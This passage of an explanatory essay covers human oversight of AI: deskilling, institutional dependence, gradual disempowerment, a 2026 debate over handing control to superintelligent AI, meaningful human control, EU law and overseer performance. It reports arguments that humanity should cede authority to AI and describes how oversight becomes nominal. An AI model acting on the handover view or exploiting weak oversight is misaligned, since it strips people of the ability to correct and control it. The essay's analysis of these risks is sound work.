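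The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues also report a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. But doctors may have improved with practice over those three years, which could hide a loss. The Polish finding is a reason to keep measuring, but it is not an established effect.

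None of this covers people who never learn the skill. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Bader asks who will be the experienced decision-maker in five years if junior staff no longer do the work that teaches judgment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can stop learning a skill even before AI can do the work well, because students and employers stop investing in it once they expect machines to take it over. They call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can make the expectation come true.

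There is weak evidence of something similar outside medicine. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, followed 2,000 of its users for six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that they came to feel slightly less capable, particularly the young adults. But people can feel less capable without being so, and Claude's users aren't a random sample of the public.

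### Dependence

An organisation can keep all its skills and still be unable to do without a system. Suppose every clerk in the benefits office can still assess a claim well by hand in forty minutes. A clerk who now signs sixty flagged claims a day could assess only twelve this way. The office would need five times as many clerks for the flagged claims alone, and more to assess the claims that now go straight to payment. The ministry has already spent the savings, and claimants now expect their money within a week.

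The director still has the authority to suspend the system, but suspending it would stop payments for months to people who live on them. In practice she won't do it, and the vendor knows this when it sets the price. Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct was meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

An organization can depend on something without losing control. Hospitals depend completely on electricity, but they decided to, they know what a power cut would do, and they keep generators. At the benefits office, by contrast, nobody worked out what would happen if they lost the system.

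### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also serve people because they depend on human participation. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because an employer needs her work. Around 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

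The next premise is that AI could remove this need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. A technology that can do nearly all cognitive work would also do the jobs that people might have moved to. Companies may even have less need to ask people for their opinions. Thezvi reports that Colgate has replaced its market research with questions to simulated consumers and claims 90 percent accuracy.

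If institutions stop needing people, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system rebels or malfunctions. A strike doesn't threaten an employer whose machines do the work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI systems would pursue it more effectively than people did. The problem also spreads, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing policy and public opinion.

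Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because the usual economic figures would look excellent.

The weakest premise seems to be that institutions serve people because they need them. Pensioners don't work, yet many democracies treat them fairly generously, presumably because they vote. One could reply that pensioners are the parents of workers and live in a state that workers pay for, so we have never seen how voters fare when nobody's labour matters. Oil states are the closest example. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, though scholars dispute how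 much of this the oil causes. Norway has remained a democracy despite its plentiful oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

The most common objection is that voters, owners and courts will keep their legal powers whatever machines can do. Norway suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that money from AI can be used to change the laws, and that owners have their own reasons to stop interfering. Like the clerk with eight minutes per file, an owner who can't follow what her company does has the right to say no but no good way of knowing when to. Even if owners stayed in control, that would be little help to people who own nothing.

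Another objection is that AI could make people better at overseeing institutions. The clerk might ask a second system to check the first, and a voter might ask one to explain a budget. This is plausible if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. But on the original argument, alignment with whoever runs a system isn't enough, because a company's perfectly obedient AI would help the company do what competition already pushes it to do. Tools for citizens would have to improve faster than tools for everyone with an interest in ignoring those citizens, and nobody knows whether they will.

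*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled, or if societies stopped it, people would keep most of their economic importance. The labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite had also been remarkably stable up to the time they wrote. The argument about gradual disempowerment is based on incentives, and there is still little direct evidence that the process has begun.

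### The handover debate

In November 2026, people began arguing publicly about whether to transfer decisions to very capable AI on purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) defines this "handover" as humanity ceding control of its future to a godlike AI while living comfortably under it. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and was surprised by how many people there considered handover one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her he didn't want it but saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

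Some people would accept handing control to an AI. As Teslo reads him, the blogger Scott Alexander would let an AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is only one observer's figure.

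On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity will, and often should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Proponents of handing over authority argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that by the same logic it becomes irrational to refuse to hand over other decisions.

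The comparison with self-driving cars is a decent argument for delegating tasks that have an agreed measure of success, but a poor one for delegating the choice of goals. Regulators can count crashes per mile and take a bad model off the road, and the passenger still chooses the destination. No equivalent measure exists for a question such as how to distribute wealth, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

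Amodei replied the same day that turning governance over to AI was "a terrible idea", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better, and that even if they did, societies should not give up legitimacy for efficiency. He distinguished governance from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often favours and which his competitors also sell. In his view, rivals who repeat slogans about human control do nothing different in their products.

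Those rivals also reject handover. According to Mills, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that nobody should be okay with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wants people to have agency over the future. OpenAI has since said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents." All the companies have a commercial interest in sounding reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do.

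Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all, a question Amodei has already answered for everyone else. Williams doesn't believe Amodei's disavowal of handover, and infers that he supports it from his writings and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz read the same record and found Amodei's public position consistent.

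Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is sound for any single task, but Ball's essay is about the combined effect of automating many tasks. If AI systems write the software, allocate the capital, draft the rules and check compliance with them, it's not clear what is left for the people who govern to do. Amodei wrote that no single decision-maker should choose which tasks to automate, and that governments, companies and consumers should each decide some of them. That is probably right, but it also means that nobody decides how much is automated overall.

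Ball despises the prospect of a handover to AI. His essay, which appeared on OpenAI's website with a note that the views were his own, came from a Harvard lecture. In the lecture, he said people in the industry agree on handover "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He admits it is difficult to describe how people would stay in charge alongside much more intelligent machines.

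In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing control to AI, but finds every alternative he knows of either worse or unstable, apart from not building superintelligence. He quotes "roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who observes that organisations converge on giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that did so have succeeded. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful that people could keep control by using AI to monitor AI, but Mowshowitz reports that even Barak expects this to fail on the current path.

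A parliament could in principle debate at length and then vote to hand control to AI. That would be a deliberate decision, but also the last one people could make about control, because nobody could reverse it if it went wrong.

### Signs of drift

One way to find out whether an organisation has delegated work or drifted is to ask whether it could run without the system for a month. The benefits office could test this on a small scale by having one team work by hand for a week, then counting how many claims it gets through and how many of its decisions differ from the system's. Failing the test does not prove drift, as the hospital's dependence on electricity shows. It is a much worse sign if the director is surprised by the result, or if nobody dares to run the test.

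The office could also compare what the score does now with what somebody approved. Bader recommends recording what a system ranks, filters and sets as the default, as well as who signed. If the score has since gained a new use, the office could check whether someone agreed to the change on a particular date or it happened without a decision.

Overrides also help show whether an office is delegating deliberately or drifting, but their number is not very informative by itself, since a good system gives people little to override. It is more useful to ask what happened after the last one. In an office that is delegating deliberately, someone checked whether the clerk or the score was right, while in one that is drifting, the clerk had to explain why she was behind on her work.

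Training and budgets change more slowly and are harder to fake. An office that still teaches new clerks to assess a claim from scratch, and keeps a current estimate of what leaving the vendor would cost, is at least preserving its option to leave.

In AI development, the comparable question is how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to regularly give the government this information. Without these reports, people outside the companies would have to guess how much of the work humans still direct.

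## What makes control of a running system meaningful

We can't tell how much control people have just from the fact that they still direct or approve an AI system's work. The clerk in the benefits office may approve every refusal without controlling any of them. To judge her control, we need to know her position in the process and what she can actually do from there.

### Gates and switches

In Baum and Laux's terms, the clerk who must sign each refusal is in the loop, acting as a gate. Someone who could only stop refusals that go out by default would be on the loop, acting as a switch. The distinction doesn't depend on how close the person sits to the machine or how often she acts.

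A widely used scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux point out that this small step on the scale turns a gate into a switch, because the system now acts unless someone stops it. The difference shows when nobody is paying attention. If the clerk falls ill, refusals that need her approval pile up unsent, while refusals she can only veto all go out.

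People on the loop can act at different times:

- **Synchronous** control means watching the system as it runs and stepping in before a decision takes effect.
- **Asynchronous** control means reviewing logs or samples afterwards, which can change only later decisions.
- **Anticipatory** control means setting limits in advance on what the system may do, and revising them in light of how it behaves.

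Control can be synchronous even when decisions are reviewed after a delay. Suppose refusal letters went out by default every Friday, and a supervisor could review the week's batch first. Her control would be synchronous because she could still stop each letter. If she reviewed the batch on Monday, it would be asynchronous, because she could only prevent similar mistakes the following week.

Baum and Laux illustrate these positions with an autonomous car. The car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, so he is in the loop for lane changes. It picks routes around traffic by itself, but he can override them, so he is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for him to correct, so he has no real synchronous control over it, even though he is behind the wheel. But if he can adjust how sensitive the braking is, or at what distance it starts, he has anticipatory control.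 Whether this car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which function is being considered.

Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from ordinary design, which also limits what a system will do later. For them, control must happen while the system is in service, concern a particular use, and remain open to revision, so a threshold that the manufacturer fixed permanently doesn't count. The benefits director has anticipatory control over how readily the system flags claims if she looks at the results every month and can change the setting. Anticipatory control is often the only kind available when a system acts too fast or too often for anyone to watch. But a limit helps only in situations somebody thought of, at least until the next revision.

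None of these positions guarantees oversight. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously, and to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks it causes. When a clerk clicks "approve" on sixty files without reading them, every refusal still requires her click. But if she would approve whatever the screen showed, she makes no difference to which claimants are refused.

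### From weapons to offices

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in British systems. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), it was a central theme in United Nations talks by 2014.

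In a briefing for diplomats at those talks, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicated it, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense. They concluded that control requires

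1. predictable, reliable and transparent technology,
2. accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context,
3. timely human action and the potential to intervene in time, and
4. accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes also insist that people must control each individual attack. A general's approval of the whole campaign isn't enough, because the law of war expects those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions for civilians in that attack. They worry that autonomous weapons will lead militaries to stretch the word "attack". If a weapon can strike scattered targets, a military might call all the strikes one attack and make one judgment at the start. The benefits office could stretch the word "decision" in the same way by having the director approve each month's refusals with one signature.

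The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted an account that would also cover cars and other civilian systems. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who can't make himself go outside to help someone fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. If we treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, the theory yields two necessary conditions for control:

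- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and use, who could understand what the system might do and that others might hold them responsible for it.

Tracking depends on how the system would behave in other circumstances, so a good record isn't enough to show it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow. It gave good results on those photos, but would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

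Suppose the benefits system has learned to flag people who moved house three times in a year, because many invalid claims in the old records came from such people. Its accuracy may look fine. But it also flags a woman who moved between shelters to escape a violent husband, and nobody in the office thinks moving house is a reason to refuse anyone. The system is tracking changes of address instead of eligibility, and the clerk can't correct this unless she can see why it flagged the claim.

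Tracing allows responsibility to start before the action. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With automated systems, the responsible person may be someone other than the operator. Pilots normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so they ought to check beforehand that it will let them do what they should. But they can't inspect everything, so they rely on engineers and mechanics. If one of those people failed, that person may be responsible instead of the pilot. In the benefits office, responsibility might lie with the director who allowed eight minutes per file, or with the vendor who never looked into why its system flagged people who moved.

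The two accounts disagree about whether a person must be involved in each decision. Emergency braking can satisfy the tracking condition without human action in the moment, provided it reliably does what drivers and legislators have good reason to want. Roff and Moyes would still require human judgment on each attack, however well a weapon tracked its commander's reasons. Tracking seems sufficient when people can state the relevant reasons in advance, as they can for braking, but is much less convincing when the important reasons emerge only in the particular case.

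Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. A minister who wants to spend less and a claimant who needs the money would want the flagging system to respond to different reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals.

### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing concern the whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the individual overseer needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has

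1. **causal power**, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects,
2. **epistemic access**, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what she could do about it,
3. **self-control**, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through, and
4. **fitting intentions**, which here means wanting to reduce risks while giving other interests their due weight.

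Each of these four conditions comes in degrees, and an overseer needs enough of each for her context. Suppose a clerk has enough of all four. She gets forty minutes per claim, sees the whole file and the reasons for the flag, can block any refusal, is well rested, and wants eligible people to get their money. We can then take the conditions away one at a time.

Suppose she lacks causal power. She discovers that a flag rests on another person's debt and rejects it, but every night the software puts rejected flags back in the queue, and a supervisor signs them in bulk. Her "reject" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish this from a real option that is unattractive. If rejecting a flag made her miss her quota, she would still have the power to do it. The office would then have to change the quota, whereas fixing the pseudo-option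 requires changing the software.

Without epistemic access, the button works but the screen shows only a score and the word "refuse". She can block any refusal, but has no idea which ones to block. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, and a better explanation from the system might help. She may also need information the system can't provide, such as that the housing register is months out of date. People who see a score first tend to notice the information that fits it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could make up their own minds before they see the output, though that would take much more than eight minutes per file.

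People can also lose epistemic access in a less obvious way. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, and whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come from the system's predictions. Even when she overrides an alert, she may still be judging by the system's standards. Their test for whether a person's judgment is independent is whether she could in principle have formed it by other means. A clerk who assessed claims for ten years before the software arrived probably could, but one who started after the office dropped its training course might not know any other way to look at a claim.

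The clerk lacks self-control when she has the whole file in front of her but can't keep her mind on the page because it is late in the day and she slept four hours. This need not be her fault. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. Telling such people to concentrate won't help much, but changing the work might. Even a conscientious routine can be discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) found that people who checked an AI system's grading test by test called this approach ineffective and frustrating.

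If the clerk lacks only fitting intentions, she has the power, knowledge and energy to override wrong refusals but knowingly lets them through, because her bonus depends on how many files she closes or because she thinks unemployed people are mostly cheats. This failure is the hardest to see from outside, because her record looks just like that of a clerk who agreed with the system. Making her explain her decisions could help, provided she has to do so when she accepts the system's decisions as well as when she overrides them.

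The careless director also lacks fitting intentions, even if she meets all four parts of the working definition of responsible control. An employer can't install good intentions like a stop button, and can probably do little more than choose people carefully and avoid paying them to ignore mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues also claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together equivalent to moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This seems to fit how people feel. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one. But the equivalence doesn't seem to hold in every case. If the clerk skipped the training that would have taught her to recognise a bad flag, she lacks the knowledge to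 oversee the system but still seems responsible. Tracing handles this case better, because it leads back to her decision to skip the training.

### Layers of oversight

A clerk who met all four conditions would still see only her own files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats oversight as work that an organisation distributes among several people. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

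"Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the job and trained people for it. If a clerk happens to notice that the system keeps flagging people who have moved, the office should listen to her, but her noticing isn't oversight in this sense.

The framework separates the task from its oversight. In its radiology example, the task is to find acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. An AI tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. The overseers include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for changes in the tool's performance over time (drift).

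Oversight itself then has at least three layers:

| Layer | What people watch | What they can do | Radiology example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs | Correct or stop an output before it does harm | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report |
| Systemic | Patterns over many cases | Retrain or redesign the system, or change how people use it | A system designer notices drift and eventually retrains the model |
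| Compliance | Whether the system meets legal and contractual duties | Enforce those duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds. Each radiologist might catch two misses in a month and think little of it. The safety officer, who sees forty across the hospital, has good reason to suspect the scanner. The compliance officer can check what the vendor promised and demand a repair. But this works only if the radiologists record their corrections and someone passes them on.

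Several layers also help because the clerk is both part of the process, since no refusal goes out without her, and the person who is supposed to check it. Baum and Laux see no contradiction in holding both roles, but they warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias. Where nobody else can do the real-time checking, they recommend an independent overseer at another layer, or software that shows the clerk where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

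More overseers are not always better, because each may assume that another is checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* tested its framework on a hiring system and found this risk between two people who were both formally responsible for oversight.

They also distinguish being able to intervene from having a feasible intervention. The benefits director has the authority to suspend the system, but she can't feasibly use it if doing so would stop payments for months. A smaller intervention, such as sending one type of flag back for full manual assessment, might give her more control in practice than the power to switch everything off.

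### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone unemployment benefits clearly has such an effect. There are exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

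If "solely" is read literally, a single signature is enough to avoid the article, because the processing is then not solely automated. Baum and Laux note that many people take the article to require a human in the loop, which a clerk who rubber-stamps everything would satisfy. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

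In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

The judgment shifts attention from the last person to sign to whatever determined the outcome. By the same reasoning, the flag in the benefits office might already be the decision, because the clerk signs nearly everything the system flags. The office could object that *SCHUFA* was about a score that one company passed to another, and that its own clerk reviews each case. It could also say that she signs nearly every flag because nearly every flag is right, which would be a good defence if the office had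 checked whether the flags were right.

The AI Act approaches oversight through the organisations that build and use AI. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. These abilities overlap a good deal with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues:

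| What the overseer must be able to do | Related condition | The clerk with eight minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Epistemic access | Sees single files but no pattern of errors |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | May know about it, but has little time to resist it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Has a line or two of reasons |
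| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power | Can leave a refusal unsigned, but her supervisor will query it |
| Interrupt the system safely | Causal power | Can't, and must ask the director |

The provider must build in a working way to stop the system, and Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the benefits office. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider.

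Neither article sets a minimum time per file, though "support" could reasonably include time. They also don't deal directly with intentions, so an office that paid its clerks for speed might still formally comply.

Baum and Laux argue that someone on the loop who meets the standard of Article 14 may protect people better than the human in the loop whom Article 22 seems to require. They are right about the quality of oversight, but Article 22 has the advantage of giving the claimant a right she can invoke herself, while regulators are mainly responsible for enforcing the duties in Articles 14 and 26.

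Those duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as public benefits, but the EU postponed them shortly before. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Until December 2027, a claimant the system wrongly flags has to rely mostly on the GDPR and her own country's administrative law.

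### When there are only seconds to decide

Military targeting is a hard test for these conditions because operators have so little time and mistakes are irreversible. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (Schwarz, 2021) describes systems that evaluate sensor data and within seconds suggest a target, which an operator can approve with a mouse click. One US Army programme aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than soldiers could manually. Its system would list "objects of interest" for a person to choose from.

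Suppose such a system shows an operator a van beside an apartment block and labels it a rocket launcher. He has ten seconds before it disappears under a bridge. He is in the loop, and he has causal power, because nothing happens if he declines. He may have good intentions, but he doesn't know whether people are at home in the building or why the system chose that label, and he has little time to think. Schwarz draws on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes slow, deliberative reasoning from the automatic kind that people use for routine events. When people reason automatically, they push doubt aside, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. Time pressure tends to make people reason this way, so the operator is likely to overlook that he doesn't know who is in the building.

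Speed alone doesn't rule out control, since soldiers have always made decisions in seconds, often with worse information. But a soldier who shoots at someone aiming at him is responding to something he can see, while the operator is responding to a label he can't check, so his approval adds very little to the label.

Some weapons must respond too quickly for a person to approve each action. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Boardman and McNeish give the example of point defence, which protects a ship or base from incoming fire. They argue that control in advance may be the only feasible kind in such cases. Commanders can limit where, when and how a system operates, set its responses to particular situations and define when it must abort.

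A captain might switch on such a system for an hour in open sea, after checking that no civilian aircraft are near, and restrict it to fast objects heading for the ship. She has no say once a missile appears, but she seems to have much more control than the man with the mouse. She made the important judgments while she had time, and the facts they rested on are unlikely to change within the hour. By contrast, nobody can know in the morning who will be standing beside a van in the afternoon. Roff and Moyes similarly say that a commander is less able to predict the outcome if the weapon is less predictable, its surroundings are more complex, and it operates over a wider area for longer.

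A last-second approval therefore adds real control only if people have already settled most of the question and a person can see and judge the rest in the time available. The operator's approval doesn't meet this standard, and the clerk's may not either. She has much longer than the operator, but if a claim takes forty minutes to assess and she has eight, she is also approving something she hasn't had time to judge.

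### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Critics of meaningful human control say the standard can't be enforced because nobody can define it. Liu and Xu report that the United States has called the term subjective, and they add that it has no universally accepted definition and is not part of existing humanitarian law. The alternatives that diplomats and researchers have used aren't clearly better. Boardman and McNeish list "appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive" control, judgment or involvement, among others.

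Roff and Moyes reply that fixating on the word "meaningful" misses its purpose, which is to mark a line that policymakers still have to draw. They accept that where to draw it is a political choice. Sterz and colleagues defend their own vague terms, such as "sufficient" knowledge, by arguing that different systems need different things. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. A precise rule that suited the robot would be pointless for the admissions tool. Philosophers are also still trying to make the concept easier to apply. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), for example, builds on the work of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

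The objection that "meaningful" is too vague a standard is fairly weak for offices and hospitals, but serious for war. Law already depends on vague standards such as "reasonable care", which work because courts apply them to one case after another and people learn from the results. The same could happen with decisions about benefits, since claimants regularly appeal against refusals. It is much less likely with weapons, because few attacks ever come before a court, and each government could keep its own reading of "meaningful" for decades.

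It is also easier to prove that control is missing than that it is sufficient. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". But an inspector can establish without one that a stop button is broken, that clerks have a fifth of the time they need, or that they approve test files the inspector has filled with errors. Participants in the UN talks have begun to discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy and has too little time, understanding or ability to affect what happens. Governments that can't agree on how much control is enough might still agree to rule out nominal control.

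Companies have an interest in keeping the standard vague. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that vendors and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without disclosing what the human does, and they compare the practice to greenwashing. The law may encourage such vagueness. If a decision falls outside Article 22 because it isn't "solely" automated, an organisation has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process without saying what that person does.

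Wilson and colleagues also dislike the "in the loop" metaphor. In early robotics the loop was real. Sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could be part of that circuit. A system that recommends refusing a claim usually has no such path for sending instructions back. The metaphor also confuses having control with being informed. A friend who keeps you "in the loop" tells you what is going on, but nobody expects you to do anything about it.

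They would prefer people to use the phrase "human in the loop" much more sparingly. Baum and Laux show that it can have a precise meaning, but that won't stop a sales department from using it loosely. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and whether there is any evidence for it. If there is no evident effect, they call it humanwashing. That label seems slightly unfair to organisations that sincerely believe in their reviewers and have never tested them, but the questions are good. The vendor of the flagging system could truthfully advertise a human in the loop, and a buyer would learn from this only that someone has to click.

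## How well human overseers perform

More than a hundred experiments have compared people and machines working together with each working alone. On average, people do better with a machine's help than on their own, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would have done alone. If the machine is the better one, a person who checks it can easily make the results worse. Vendors who advertise a human in the loop imply that the person improves decisions, and the experiments only partly support this.

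### Trusting too much and too little

Overseers who defer to a machine too much show automation bias. They act on its bad outputs and miss problems it didn't flag. For example, a clerk might sign a wrong refusal because the score is high. Overseers can also reject correct outputs without good reason, which is called algorithm aversion, such as when a clerk blocks a correct refusal because she dislikes the software.

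Automation bias affects both ordinary users and experts. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 to 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but they still showed the bias.

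A better AI can also make people less careful. The same review cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less attentively and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites work by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

Human overseers can approve an AI system's wrong decisions or block its correct ones, and a remedy for one failing may worsen the other. If a director warns her clerks that the system is often wrong, they may sign fewer wrong refusals but also block more correct ones. We therefore need to count both kinds of mistake to know whether an overseer is doing well.

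### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of how well people do alone, how well AI does alone, and how well they do together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured all three. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the benefits clerk does.

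They reported differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The averages are similar:

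| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this clearly, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

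| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

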